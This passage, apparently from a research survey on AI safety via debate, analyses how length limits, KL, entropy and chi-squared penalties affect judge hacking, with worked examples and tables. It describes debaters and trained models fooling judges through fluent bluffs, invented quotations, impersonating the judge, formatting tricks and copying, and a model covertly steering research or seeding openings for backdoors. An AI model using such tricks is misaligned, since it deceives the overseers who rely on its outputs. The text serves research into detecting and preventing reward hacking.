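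The most direct change is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict. The critic would then gain reward by defending right answers and lose it by bluffing against them. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic this way, but it improved only slowly, and they did not train a proposer against it. This reward still does not require honest arguments, because a critic can lead the judge to the correct verdict by inventing a flaw in a wrong answer.

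This approach also requires knowing the correct answers, which developers lack in the cases where they would need debate. They could train the critic on questions with known answers and then use it on others, but nobody has shown that its honesty would carry over. They could instead let a stronger model decide which verdicts are correct, but the critic would then be trained on that model's errors and could learn to exploit them, as it did the first judge's.

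## Limits on length

Kenton and colleagues limited how many words their critic could show the judge, a simpler measure than adding new turns or payoffs. A word limit is easy to enforce and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it restricts an honest critic as well as a dishonest one.

### Caps and penalties

A hard cap is a maximum that a debater cannot exceed, usually because the software cuts the text off at that point. A soft penalty allows longer text but lowers the debater's reward in proportion to the excess. For text over the limit,

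reward = share of votes − k × (words − limit)

where k is the price of each extra word. As an invented example, let the limit be 100 words and k be 0.005. A critique of 160 words then loses 60 × 0.005 = 0.30. The extra 60 words are worth writing only if they raise the critic's share of the votes by more than 0.30. With eight votes, each worth 0.125, they would have to win over at least three.

The share of votes can never rise by more than 1, so at this rate the penalty on a critique longer than 300 words will always outweigh the votes it gains. A soft penalty therefore also imposes a hard cap, well above the nominal limit. Between the nominal limit and the cap, the critic will add words whenever they gain more votes than the penalty takes away. For example, if 60 words of repetition reliably win half the votes, the critic will include them despite the deduction.

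Kenton and colleagues stated the length limit in the prompt and enforced it with a soft penalty. The limit applied to critiques and rebuttals, but not to the proposer's solution. They add in their post that the critic's hidden reasoning could be any length, so the critic could search for errors without limit and only had to keep its report to the judge short. It could equally use that reasoning to compose the most convincing false critique that fits in a hundred words.

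### Why a limit might help

If a judge favours long text regardless of its content, a critic can win votes by padding, and a length limit removes that advantage. How common this bias still is depends on the judge and the test. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five 2026 language-model judges and found that verbosity still biased all of them. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, had almost disappeared from the same judges.

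*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of length bias varies between judges. When one of two answers was an expanded version of the other, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama judges leaned towards the longer one, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44. A Claude judge leaned slightly towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was truncated, every judge correctly preferred the complete one in at least 88% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, with scores below 0.011, but it used only one rubric and one way of measuring length, and it warns against generalising from them.

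*Judging the Judges* did find a preference for length in the Gemini family, which includes Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because these studies of length preference asked judges to choose between two answers. A debate judge reads one solution and an attack on it, and may treat a long attack differently from a long answer.

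A limit could also help a judge with no preference for long text, because it leaves less room for manipulation of any kind. Irving and colleagues made this argument about human judges in "AI safety via debate". They worried that a capable system might talk a person into doing something dangerous, but thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough. If every statement had to be very short, manipulation would take many statements, and the opponent could expose it along the way.

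In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that this would be hard for the opponent, which would have to know about the same weakness in the judge, recognise the attempt, and convince the judge before the attempt succeeded. Christiano, one of the paper's three authors, replied that he was not convinced that debate would defend against such attacks. When the commenter asked whether the paper was more optimistic than he was, Christiano called its wording a compromise not far from his own view, and said that restricting debaters to short sentences helps but does not fix the problem.

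The 2018 argument also depends on the opponent speaking between the statements. If the debate has no rebuttal, a length limit reduces how much manipulation the critic can fit in, but the proposer still can't point it out.

Some manipulation is short enough to fit within a length limit. The "Thought process:" trick is two words long, and the invented quotations that fooled the weakened judge stayed within the word limits. A limit is more likely to stop tactics that depend on volume, such as raising more doubtful objections than the judge can check.

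Researchers could separate the two explanations with a simple experiment that pads critiques with filler that makes no new claims and checks whether the judge's votes change. If they do, the judge is biased towards length, and a better judge might make the limit unnecessary. If only additional claims win votes, even a judge without that bias would need some protection.

### Debate training with and without limits

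In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic's text became much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards verbose text. Only their post mentions that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. With limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, training was stable, although the critic became more aggressive at 150.

The evidence from runs with limits is much better than the evidence from runs without them. Kenton and colleagues describe the unlimited runs in a few sentences, without curves, accuracy figures or critique lengths. They also mention that balancing the game took care and iteration, so the preliminary and final runs may have differed in more than the word limit. A clean test would repeat one of the published runs without the limit and keep everything else the same.

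It is also uncertain whether the extra words won the votes. Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's text for reasons unrelated to the judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs in which answers were often correct but kept getting longer for no gain. It attributes the growth to how the training algorithm combines the contributions of individual tokens, which can in effect reward each additional token. Its main remedy is to average over the tokens within each answer before averaging across answers, with a hard length cap only as a backstop. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so outsiders cannot check whether something similar lengthened their critiques.

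Each limit had one run with the standard critic prompt, so the critic's greater aggression at 150 words could be due to chance. It is also unknown when a limit becomes too loose, because no runs tested limits between 150 words and no limit. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, a cap of 768 tokens, somewhat under 600 words, did not stop the critic from hacking the judge. This is a rough hint that such a cap is too loose, but their main judge was much weaker, so the hacking may not be due to the cap.

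Since the limits did not apply to the solution, any preference for long text would now have favoured the proposer. In this respect a word limit resembles the handicap that Irving and colleagues had suggested borrowing from Go, where the player who moves second receives extra points to make up for the order of play. The points could be adjusted until the two sides win about as often as they should. A word limit is cruder, because it changes what the critic can say as well as how often it wins.

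### What a limit costs

A critic may need more words than the limit allows to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add in their post that the judge might then miss subtle flaws in the proposer's solutions.

The successful critique about the cubic equation shows how much work a short critique can leave to the judge. The critic used about 70 of the 100 words allowed and did not prove its claim. The judge supplied the proof in an evaluation of well over a thousand words. At the value the proposer had chosen, the equation could have three real roots only if all three were equal, which would require them to sum to 3, but the proposer's value for the sum was about 3.62. A judge that could not do this algebra would have had to trust the critic, and a false objection of the same length would have looked just as convincing.

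The penalty can discourage a critique that would improve the verdict. Suppose the critic in the invented example has found a real error. In 100 words it can state the error and win 45% of the votes. In 160 words it can also prove the error and win 70%. The proof adds 0.25 to the reward but incurs a penalty of 0.30, so training teaches the critic to leave it out. A bluff that works in 100 words incurs no penalty. Because accusations are usually shorter than explanations, a length limit tends to disadvantage critics that support their claims.

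Lowering the penalty to 0.002 per word would reduce the deduction to 0.12, and the critic would include the proof. But the longest critique whose reward could offset its deduction would grow from 300 words to 600. A developer has to choose between these risks without knowing how many words a critic needs to explain a typical error.

Rebuttals have the same problem, because Kenton and colleagues applied the limit to them too. A critic can claim in one sentence that the proposer misread the question, while the proposer may need a paragraph to show that it did not. Allowing the rebuttal more words than the critique would help, but it would also give the proposer more room to persuade the judge.

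### Longer tasks

A solution to a competition mathematics problem is short enough for a judge to read in full, and 150 words can cover much of what is wrong with it. An agent's record of its work can be millions of tokens long. A limit that suits mathematics may therefore be too tight for the tasks where developers would most need debate.

A short critique can easily point out an error in one place, because naming a line or quoting a sentence takes few words however long the document is. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments of this kind with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Only the debaters can read the story, and they support their claims to the judge with certified quotations from it. Certification prevents debaters from inventing quotations, so a short critique can direct the judge to evidence that needs no further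 explanation.

Other errors are spread across many parts of the work. A research summary may be misleading because of everything it omits, and an agent may have taken twenty steps that each look harmless on their own. To show such an error, a critic has to point to many places, and the more places there are, the more words it needs. Raising the limit for longer tasks, in proportion to their length, would make room for this, but also for the tactics that the limit is meant to prevent.

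The commenter on the 2018 paper also argued that if each statement must be short, a debate about a large piece of work needs an impractical number of turns. If the number of turns is also limited, the debate favours answers that a debater can defend briefly. In the commenter's example, debaters discussing a program cannot explain why its overall design is good, so they optimise it for size and speed, which are easier to argue about. Irving agreed that this bias exists, but said one could also call it a bias towards answers people can be confident of. He left open whether it would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know".

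In another online discussion, a commenter proposed that each debater first write out its whole argument in terms the judge can understand. The debate would then consist of short quotations from the opponent's text, and a debater whose claim was challenged would have to quote the sentences that support it. This way, the judge reads only a little even when the argument is long. The reply was that this works only for questions where a debater can write the whole argument down.

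### Moving the exploit elsewhere

Length penalties are also common in training without a critic, where a model's answers tend to grow. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average response of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward to discourage length kept the average at 1,178, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A model judge assigns that score, so the result shows that the model could raise its score without the extra text, but it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that without a length penalty, visible answers grew rapidly while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. With a penalty, both grew moderately.

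These penalties clearly control length. But a model that can no longer gain by writing more may turn to another weakness in whatever scores it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this happening. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, and used

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

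with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. As λ increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions that the model answered in its own words fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was responsible.

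The trained model became more assertive and less accurate, probably because a length penalty discourages caveats, which take up words, and because reward models tend to give higher scores to text that sounds confident.

A typical correction for length bias measures how much the score depends on length in a fixed set of responses and subtracts that amount. This necessarily removes the bias on those responses, but training leads the model to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Testers also have to examine what a model writes after optimisation against the corrected score, and track other features such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence to show that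 it had removed a bias. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also criticises methods aimed at length bias for not addressing the reward model's wider errors.

The same harm is less likely in debate training. Lamparth and colleagues penalized every token of the answers that users would receive, whereas Kenton and colleagues penalized only words over a threshold in turns that users never see. Their proposer's accuracy did not fall.

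Kenton and colleagues saw the most aggressive critiques at the loosest length limit, which fits better with the idea that extra words give a critic more room for rhetoric than with the idea that the limit made the critic swap length for emphasis. The critic may still have made that swap, since a length penalty could encourage overconfidence like its bold type and talk of irrefutable flaws, but then the tightest limit should have produced the most emphasis. The evidence is weak because there were so few runs.

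## Penalties on entropy, naturalness and drift

A debater can fit a trick into very few words, so developers may also want to restrict what kind of text it writes. One way is to lower its reward for text that the reference model (the model before debate training) would have been unlikely to write. This could help if the judge works reasonably well on ordinary text and most tricks are unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason to expect tricks to be unusual. In their traffic example, the system hacked its reward by blocking on-ramps, where human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely. Like a word limit, this penalty can be applied without knowing the correct answers.

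### How the three measures fit together

Entropy measures how spread out a model's outputs are. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model responds to a question with text y, its entropy is

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), summed over all texts y

A model that always writes the same text has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally likely to write any of eight texts has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.08 with natural logarithms.

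The naturalness of a text y is ref(y), the probability that the reference model writes it. A naturalness penalty is equal to −log ref(y). The penalty is 1.6 for a text with probability 0.2 and 13.8 for a text with probability one in a million.

Drift is how far the trained model's whole distribution has moved from the reference model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y))

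Splitting the logarithm of the ratio shows how the three are related:

KL(π‖ref) = −H(π) + E_π[−log ref(y)]

Here E_π means the average over texts the trained model writes. A KL penalty subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a strength β, from the reward. It therefore combines an entropy bonus with a naturalness penalty. Suppose the reference model writes each of two texts with probability 0.2. A trained model that always writes the first has a KL divergence of 1.61. If it writes each half the time, the naturalness term is still 1.61 but the entropy is 0.69, so the divergence falls to 0.92.

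An entropy bonus and an entropy penalty have opposite effects, so it matters which one a developer means by "penalising entropy". The bonus rewards variety and discourages a model from using one trick in every answer, while the penalty rewards concentration. With enough training, an entropy penalty leads the model to write only the text the judge scores highest, as it would without the penalty. An entropy penalty can still serve other purposes, such as shortening reasoning. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) does this by penalising tokens at which the model was very uncertain what to write next, but only in the excess part of correct answers that run longer than necessary.

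An entropy bonus without a naturalness penalty rewards variety whether or not the text makes sense. Meaningless strings far outnumber meaningful ones, so a strong bonus pushes the model towards gibberish. The KL penalty avoids this by rewarding variety only among texts the reference model might have generated.

In practice, software computes the KL divergence token by token and adds up the results. A trick therefore incurs most of its penalty where the text departs from what the reference model would have written. Once a solution contains the opening of a forged review of itself, written in the critic's voice, the rest of the review is fairly predictable and adds little to the penalty.

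### Where training ends up under a KL penalty

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for text y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula as

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

and substitute this into the objective, which becomes

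E_π[r] − β KL(π‖ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The right-hand side is therefore largest when π equals π*. The relative probability of any two texts is then

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Take an honest argument with reference probability 0.2 and reward 0.7, and a rare trick with reference probability 0.000001 and reward 1. At β = 0.1, the trick ends up about 0.0001 times as likely as the honest argument. At β = 0.02 it is about 16 times as likely. The two are equally likely when

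β = (1 − 0.7) / log(0.2/0.000001) ≈ 0.025

The example can also include a fluent bluff, a wrong but ordinary-sounding argument with reference probability 0.05 and reward 0.9. The bluff becomes more likely than the honest argument when β is below 0.2/log 4, or about 0.14. At β = 0.1, which nearly eliminates the rare trick, the bluff is almost twice as likely as the honest argument.

The table gives the best policy at several strengths, assuming that all the reference model's other texts are wrong and earn 0.3.

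| β | Honest argument | Fluent bluff | Rare trick | Other wrong answers | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 5% | 0.0001% | 75% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | <0.01% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 31% | <0.01% | 23% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 63% | <0.01% | 2% | 0.82 | 1.71 |
| 0.05 | 7% | 93% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0.89 | 2.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.02% | 99.7% | 0.3% | <0.01% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
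| 0.005 | <0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | <0.01% | 1.00 | 13.8 |

As the penalty weakens, the judge's average reward keeps rising, while the share of honest arguments rises to about 46% and then collapses. Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation, and the standard reference for it is Gao et al. (2023). *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites that work for the finding that optimising a learned reward degrades the true objective. Researchers still use Gao et al.'s experimental design, in which a large reward model stands in for the truth and a smaller one provides the training reward.

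A KL penalty also makes it harder to learn correct answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose that, on a hard problem, the reference model finds the right solution once in a thousand attempts and otherwise gives the same plausible wrong one. The judge scores the right solution 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3. With β = 0.2, the trained model would still be right only 2% of the time, and it would favor the right solution only if β were below about 0.09. But the bluff in the earlier example beats the honest argument at any β below 0.14, so no single β for the whole training set can both suppress that bluff and let the model learn this solution.

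### Rare tricks and fluent ones

Some tricks look strange enough for a naturalness penalty to catch. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models, trained on a self-verification signal, that learned to insert stray non-English tokens. In one story, a string of symbols appeared where the name of a small-town reporter's newspaper should have been. These tokens are very unlikely under the reference model, so a KL term would penalize them heavily.

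In the same study, a model trained with rubrics repeated itself more, with a repetition score of 13.58 against 11.51 before training. Repetition is harder to penalise in this way, because language models tend to assign a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared.

Other tricks use only ordinary text. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a model learned to win approval from a GPT-4o judge by using headers, bold type, bullet points and made-up "Key context" sections. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, 59% of its responses contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Chatbots often write headers, so the reference model would rate such a response as quite natural.

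Most of the tricks that Kenton and colleagues saw in debate training resemble headers more than stray symbols, because they probably also appear in ordinary solutions. Their proposer adopted an authoritative tone and skipped steps, and their critic used bold type and invented quotations. Impersonating the judge is probably less common in ordinary solutions, so a KL penalty might have worked better against it. A developer could check by sampling the reference model and counting how often it uses each trick.

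Training may also fail to discover a rare trick even without a penalty. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty in their judge-hacking runs, yet one trick did not become common because the starting model produced it only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and a reward can reinforce only what the model writes. For tests on other judges, they seeded tricks so that the model used them in about 4% of its answers. If the judge accepts a trick one time in ten, this rate gives about one rewarded use per training step. The tricks that a KL penalty suppresses best are therefore often ones that a short training run would rarely find.

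This protection disappears if the reference model has already learned the trick. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), slight contamination is enough to start a hack that reinforcement learning then amplifies. Contamination also weakens the KL penalty, because it makes the trick more likely under the reference model. If the trick in the worked example had a reference probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, β would have to stay above 0.057, more than twice the earlier threshold, to keep the trick less likely than the honest argument.

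*Wrong the Same Way* also explains why tricks that work on many questions have an advantage. When a checker rejects a wrong answer on one prompt, training makes the model less likely to give it on other prompts. Training therefore suppresses answers that the checker accepts on few prompts and amplifies those it accepts on many.

### How strong the penalty is in practice

The rare trick in the example beats the honest argument if it earns at least 12.2 × β more reward, because log(0.2/0.000001) is about 12.2. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists a β of 0.04, at which the trick would need to earn 0.49 more. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares β values of 0 and 0.02, and at 0.02 the trick would need to earn 0.24 more. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which trains models on a safety judge's estimated probability of harm,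 uses a β of 0.001 in its main setting, at which an advantage of about 0.01 would be enough.

These figures depend on the scale of the reward, which many algorithms change during training. Pham and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which divides the reward by σ, the standard deviation of rewards within a group of answers. GRPO does not divide the penalty, so the effect is roughly the same as multiplying β by σ. With a σ of 0.1, a nominal β of 0.04 acts like 0.004. The penalty is therefore weakest when the judge gives the answers similar scores, and small stylistic advantages can then decide which answer the algorithm reinforces.

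The formula for π* describes the result of unlimited training, but actual runs stop earlier. A model trained briefly, or with a low learning rate, may stay close to the reference model even if β is tiny. Two runs with the same β can therefore drift by very different amounts, so reporting the KL divergence alongside β is more informative. Best-of-n selection drifts by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.4 for n = 10. In the table, the honest share has already begun to fall at a drift of 1.7, but the rare trick takes over only at 13.8. An experiment with best-of-10 could therefore reveal fluent bluffs but miss rare tricks.

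### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty of any strength can fail to prevent reward hacking if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases. Pham and colleagues cite "Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa and colleagues, 2024) for this result.

A short calculation shows why. Let P(t) be the probability that the reference model writes a text whose reward exceeds its true value by more than t. Suppose the trained model behaves like the reference model most of the time but, with a small probability ε, writes one of these texts. Then

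gain in reward is about ε × t, and KL divergence ≤ ε × log(1/P(t))

If P(t) shrinks exponentially, log(1/P(t)) grows in proportion to t, so each unit of KL divergence adds a limited amount of reward. If instead P(t) = 1/t², then at t = 10,000 and ε = 0.001 the model gains about 10 units of reward with a KL divergence of less than 0.02. Larger values of t give even more reward per unit of KL divergence, so no fixed β can stop the reward from growing. The model hardly changes its usual behaviour, and nearly all of the extra reward comes from errors.

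In the debate training described so far, the reward is a share of votes and cannot exceed 1, which rules out this failure. Under the best policy, no text can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, so a text with a probability of one in a million could rise to about 2% at most. At β = 0.02 the limit is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too high to give any practical protection. Replacing the vote share with an unbounded score from a reward model would remove the limit.

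### A steeper penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

χ²(π‖ref) = E_π[π(y)/ref(y)] − 1

It uses the ratio of probabilities itself instead of the ratio's logarithm. For a model that always writes the same text, the two divergences are:

| Text | Reference probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
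| Fluent bluff | 0.05 | 3.0 | 19 |
| Rare trick | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. Let ρ be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, and measure each reward's improvement in standard deviations, also on that behaviour. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) × (improvement in training reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

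If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. The bound suggests maximising the training reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the training reward's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). The penalty can therefore be weaker when the judge agrees more closely with the truth.

In the invented example, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, ρ is about 0.74 and λ about 0.13. The best policy writes the honest argument 69% of the time and the bluff 31%, whereas a KL penalty of any strength keeps the honest share at or below about 46%. The rare trick becomes only about eight times as common as before, because a text's probability now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. The improvement depends, though, on the reference model writing the honest argument four times as often as the bluff. If it wrote both equally often, the bluff would be more likely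 under either penalty because its reward is higher.

In experiments with language models, the χ² penalty has only a small advantage over the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training with no penalty. It was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The χ² runs varied less, and the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

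These results also use the best strength for each penalty, chosen using the true reward, which debate developers would not have. They could estimate ρ from questions with known answers, but the estimate would apply only to similar questions, and judges may be much less accurate on open-ended ones.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalising unusual situations as well as unusual actions. They trained a system to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the drug's cost. Giving only slightly less insulin at each step kept the system close to the reference behaviour, but patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. With an ordinary action-based KL penalty, the true reward was no better than before training (−73.4 against −72.6, in thousands). A χ² penalty on unusual combinations of situation and action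 raised it to −47.6.

The two approaches are equivalent for a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for conversations with many turns. A debate could have the same problem if small shifts in each turn added up to transcripts the judge handles badly. Such shifts can accumulate only a little in two or three turns, so the problem matters more for long debates and for agents that take many steps before the debate begins.

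### When a penalty moves the hack

Pham and colleagues tested KL and copying penalties on models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checking model judged to be supported by the passages. Copying earns this reward easily because a copied sentence is almost always supported. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-9B on the ASQA benchmark. A sentence counts as empty if the checking model judges it to be supported by the question alone, like "The song was released" for a question about a song. Exact match measures whether the answer contains the expected facts. All columns except words are percentages.

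| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| No added penalty | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. The formula for π* would predict this, because the model already refused 6% of questions before training and could refuse more often with little drift. Exact match still fell much less with the penalty, by 3.7 points instead of 17.9. The copying penalty did more harm than adding no penalty. Across the models and benchmarks that Pham and colleagues tested, the two penalties led to more copying, shorter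 or emptier answers, or more refusals in about nine cases out of ten.

Rewarding good format can make a model worse at the task itself. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* reports an experiment in which training on a format-only reward raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

*What Broke & Why* recommends multiplying the format reward by the correctness reward, so that good format earns nothing when the answer is wrong. A debate developer could multiply a naturalness bonus by the correctness reward in the same way, but the judge would have to decide which answers are correct, so a debater that won the verdict with a fluent bluff would also receive the bonus.

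Pham and colleagues conclude that penalising one quantity only moves the optimiser to another shortcut, since the reward still credits any sentence the checker cannot reject. They instead change the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copying it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of models and benchmarks, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and none of the shortcuts appeared. This was possible because they could define copying and emptiness precisely and check for them automatically, whereas nobody has such a test for a bluff.

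Keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour may not prevent reward hacking if the model later trains more freely. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, amplifies reward hacking once a reasoning model adapts online.

### Penalising two debaters

In debate, a developer can set β separately for the proposer and the critic. A very large β keeps the critic almost identical to the frozen reference model, and a β of zero lets it train freely, so intermediate values give critics between the two kinds compared earlier.

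An intermediate value of β could discourage bluffing. Suppose that on correct answers the reference critic concedes 80% of the time, winning no votes, and bluffs 20% of the time, winning two of the judge's eight votes. The best policy for the trained critic would then bluff 75% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 29% of the time at β = 0.5. The judge can get useful information from the remaining concessions, which unpenalised training would remove.

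The penalty also restrains honest criticism. Suppose that on wrong answers the reference critic writes a precise refutation once in a hundred attempts and otherwise makes a vague complaint. The refutation wins 90% of the votes and the complaint 40%. At β = 0.1, the critic learns to write the refutation 60% of the time, but at β = 0.5 it does so less than 3% of the time. It is easier to suppress bluffing without also suppressing refutations if the reference model is already good at finding errors.

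Entropy is also useful in debate for a reason that doesn't apply to training against a fixed judge: a predictable player is easier to beat. Suppose a proposer can hide an error in either of two steps and the critic can examine only one. If the proposer always uses the step that worked best in the past, the critic can learn to look there. The proposer then switches, the critic follows, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Players avoid this cycle by choosing partly at random.

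*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies this idea mathematically. It measures a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned over T rounds by always playing the single move that was best in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game have average regret close to zero, their average play is close to an equilibrium. The difficulty is that the number of possible moves, N, is very large, because every text a debater could write is a move.

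Earlier work showed that even if each player can efficiently find its best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √N, where N is the number of possible texts. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, √N is about 10¹⁵. If the player adds random noise to each text's score before choosing the highest, which gives a smoothed best response, regret grows only as √(T log N) over T rounds. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 0.08 per round after 10,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues designed an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate for a stricter form of regret as well.

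Smoothing is closely related to an entropy bonus. Their algorithm draws its noise from a Gumbel distribution. Adding Gumbel noise of scale β to each text's reward and choosing the text with the highest total selects text y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). This is exactly the best policy under an entropy bonus of strength β. Adding β log ref(y) to each text's reward as well gives the best policy under a KL penalty.

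The guarantee applies to the game as the judge scores it. If a trick reliably fools the judge and the critic cannot expose it, the equilibrium includes that trick, and smoothing helps the players find it. Chen and colleagues' theory is therefore a reason to expect steadier training, but not correct verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with prompted debaters and no training. Two copies of GPT-3.5 argued for a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 reading-comprehension questions. A third copy, which couldn't see the passage, acted as judge and gave a probability for each answer after each of up to five rounds. In the control condition, the debaters always wrote their most probable next token. The other conditions had the debaters sample at random, added noise to the probabilities the debaters saw, or did both. The judge was right more often in all three, but the improvement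 was statistically significant only when the changes were combined (p = 0.045, one-tailed). With three versions tested on 100 questions, a result this close to the usual threshold is weak evidence.

Evidence from training is harder to interpret. The comparisons by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues changed the critic, the judge, the prompts, the length limit or the turns, so they do not isolate the effect of a KL or entropy term. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) trains a generator against a critic but uses the same KL coefficient for every method. An informative experiment would repeat one debate set-up at several values of the KL coefficient β, varying the proposer's and the critic's separately, and report drift, proposer accuracy and the judge's two error rates. It would also need a single-player baseline at each value, because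 a KL penalty slows learning and could make training look stable in the same way a low learning rate does.

### Free choices and hidden aims

Many tasks have several equally good solutions, and a reward based on the judge's verdict on quality does not determine which one the model picks. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Pfau describes how a model could use this freedom to pursue its own aim. Each response might both look and be reasonable, while the model consistently steers researchers away from one promising direction or leaves openings in a codebase for a later backdoor. This is a related weakness of the same reward, but it falls outside judge hacking as defined here because the judge makes no error about any single answer.

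For example, suppose a program could use any of eight equally suitable software libraries, one of which has a flaw that only the model knows about. Choosing that library once is not suspicious, since a model with no hidden aim would do so one time in eight. Choosing it in each of 20 separate projects would happen by chance less than once in 10¹⁸ tries.

An entropy bonus would in principle solve this, because it makes each text's probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so texts with equal rewards end up equally likely. A KL penalty preserves the reference model's proportions among such texts, so if the reference model already favoured the flawed library, the trained model would continue to favour it.

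Pfau considers full maximum-entropy training intractable because the space of possible texts and programs is too large for training to reach the ideal spread. He instead outlines an adversarial game in which the best strategy is to choose among high-reward solutions in a way that looks random to a limited class of tests. In the library example, one player might look for patterns in the other's choices and earn reward for finding them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Pfau works on alignment, later developed the idea in a 2025 post, "Unexploitable search".

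The proposal depends on the reward identifying good solutions. If the judge accepts fluent bluffs, a model that chooses at random among high-scoring answers will sometimes choose a bluff. The class of tests is also limited, so a capable model might follow a pattern that none of them can detect. In the talk, Pfau describes the game as something his team has been thinking about and gives no algorithm or experimental results.

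## Judges that check for themselves

Penalizing a debater's text doesn't fix the judge's weaknesses, so a debater can still exploit them with a fluent bluff. The alternative is to change how the judge reaches its verdict. Ideally, the verdict would depend only on claims the judge has checked. The judge could still make mistakes, but rewriting a wrong solution more persuasively, without changing its claims, would not affect the verdict.

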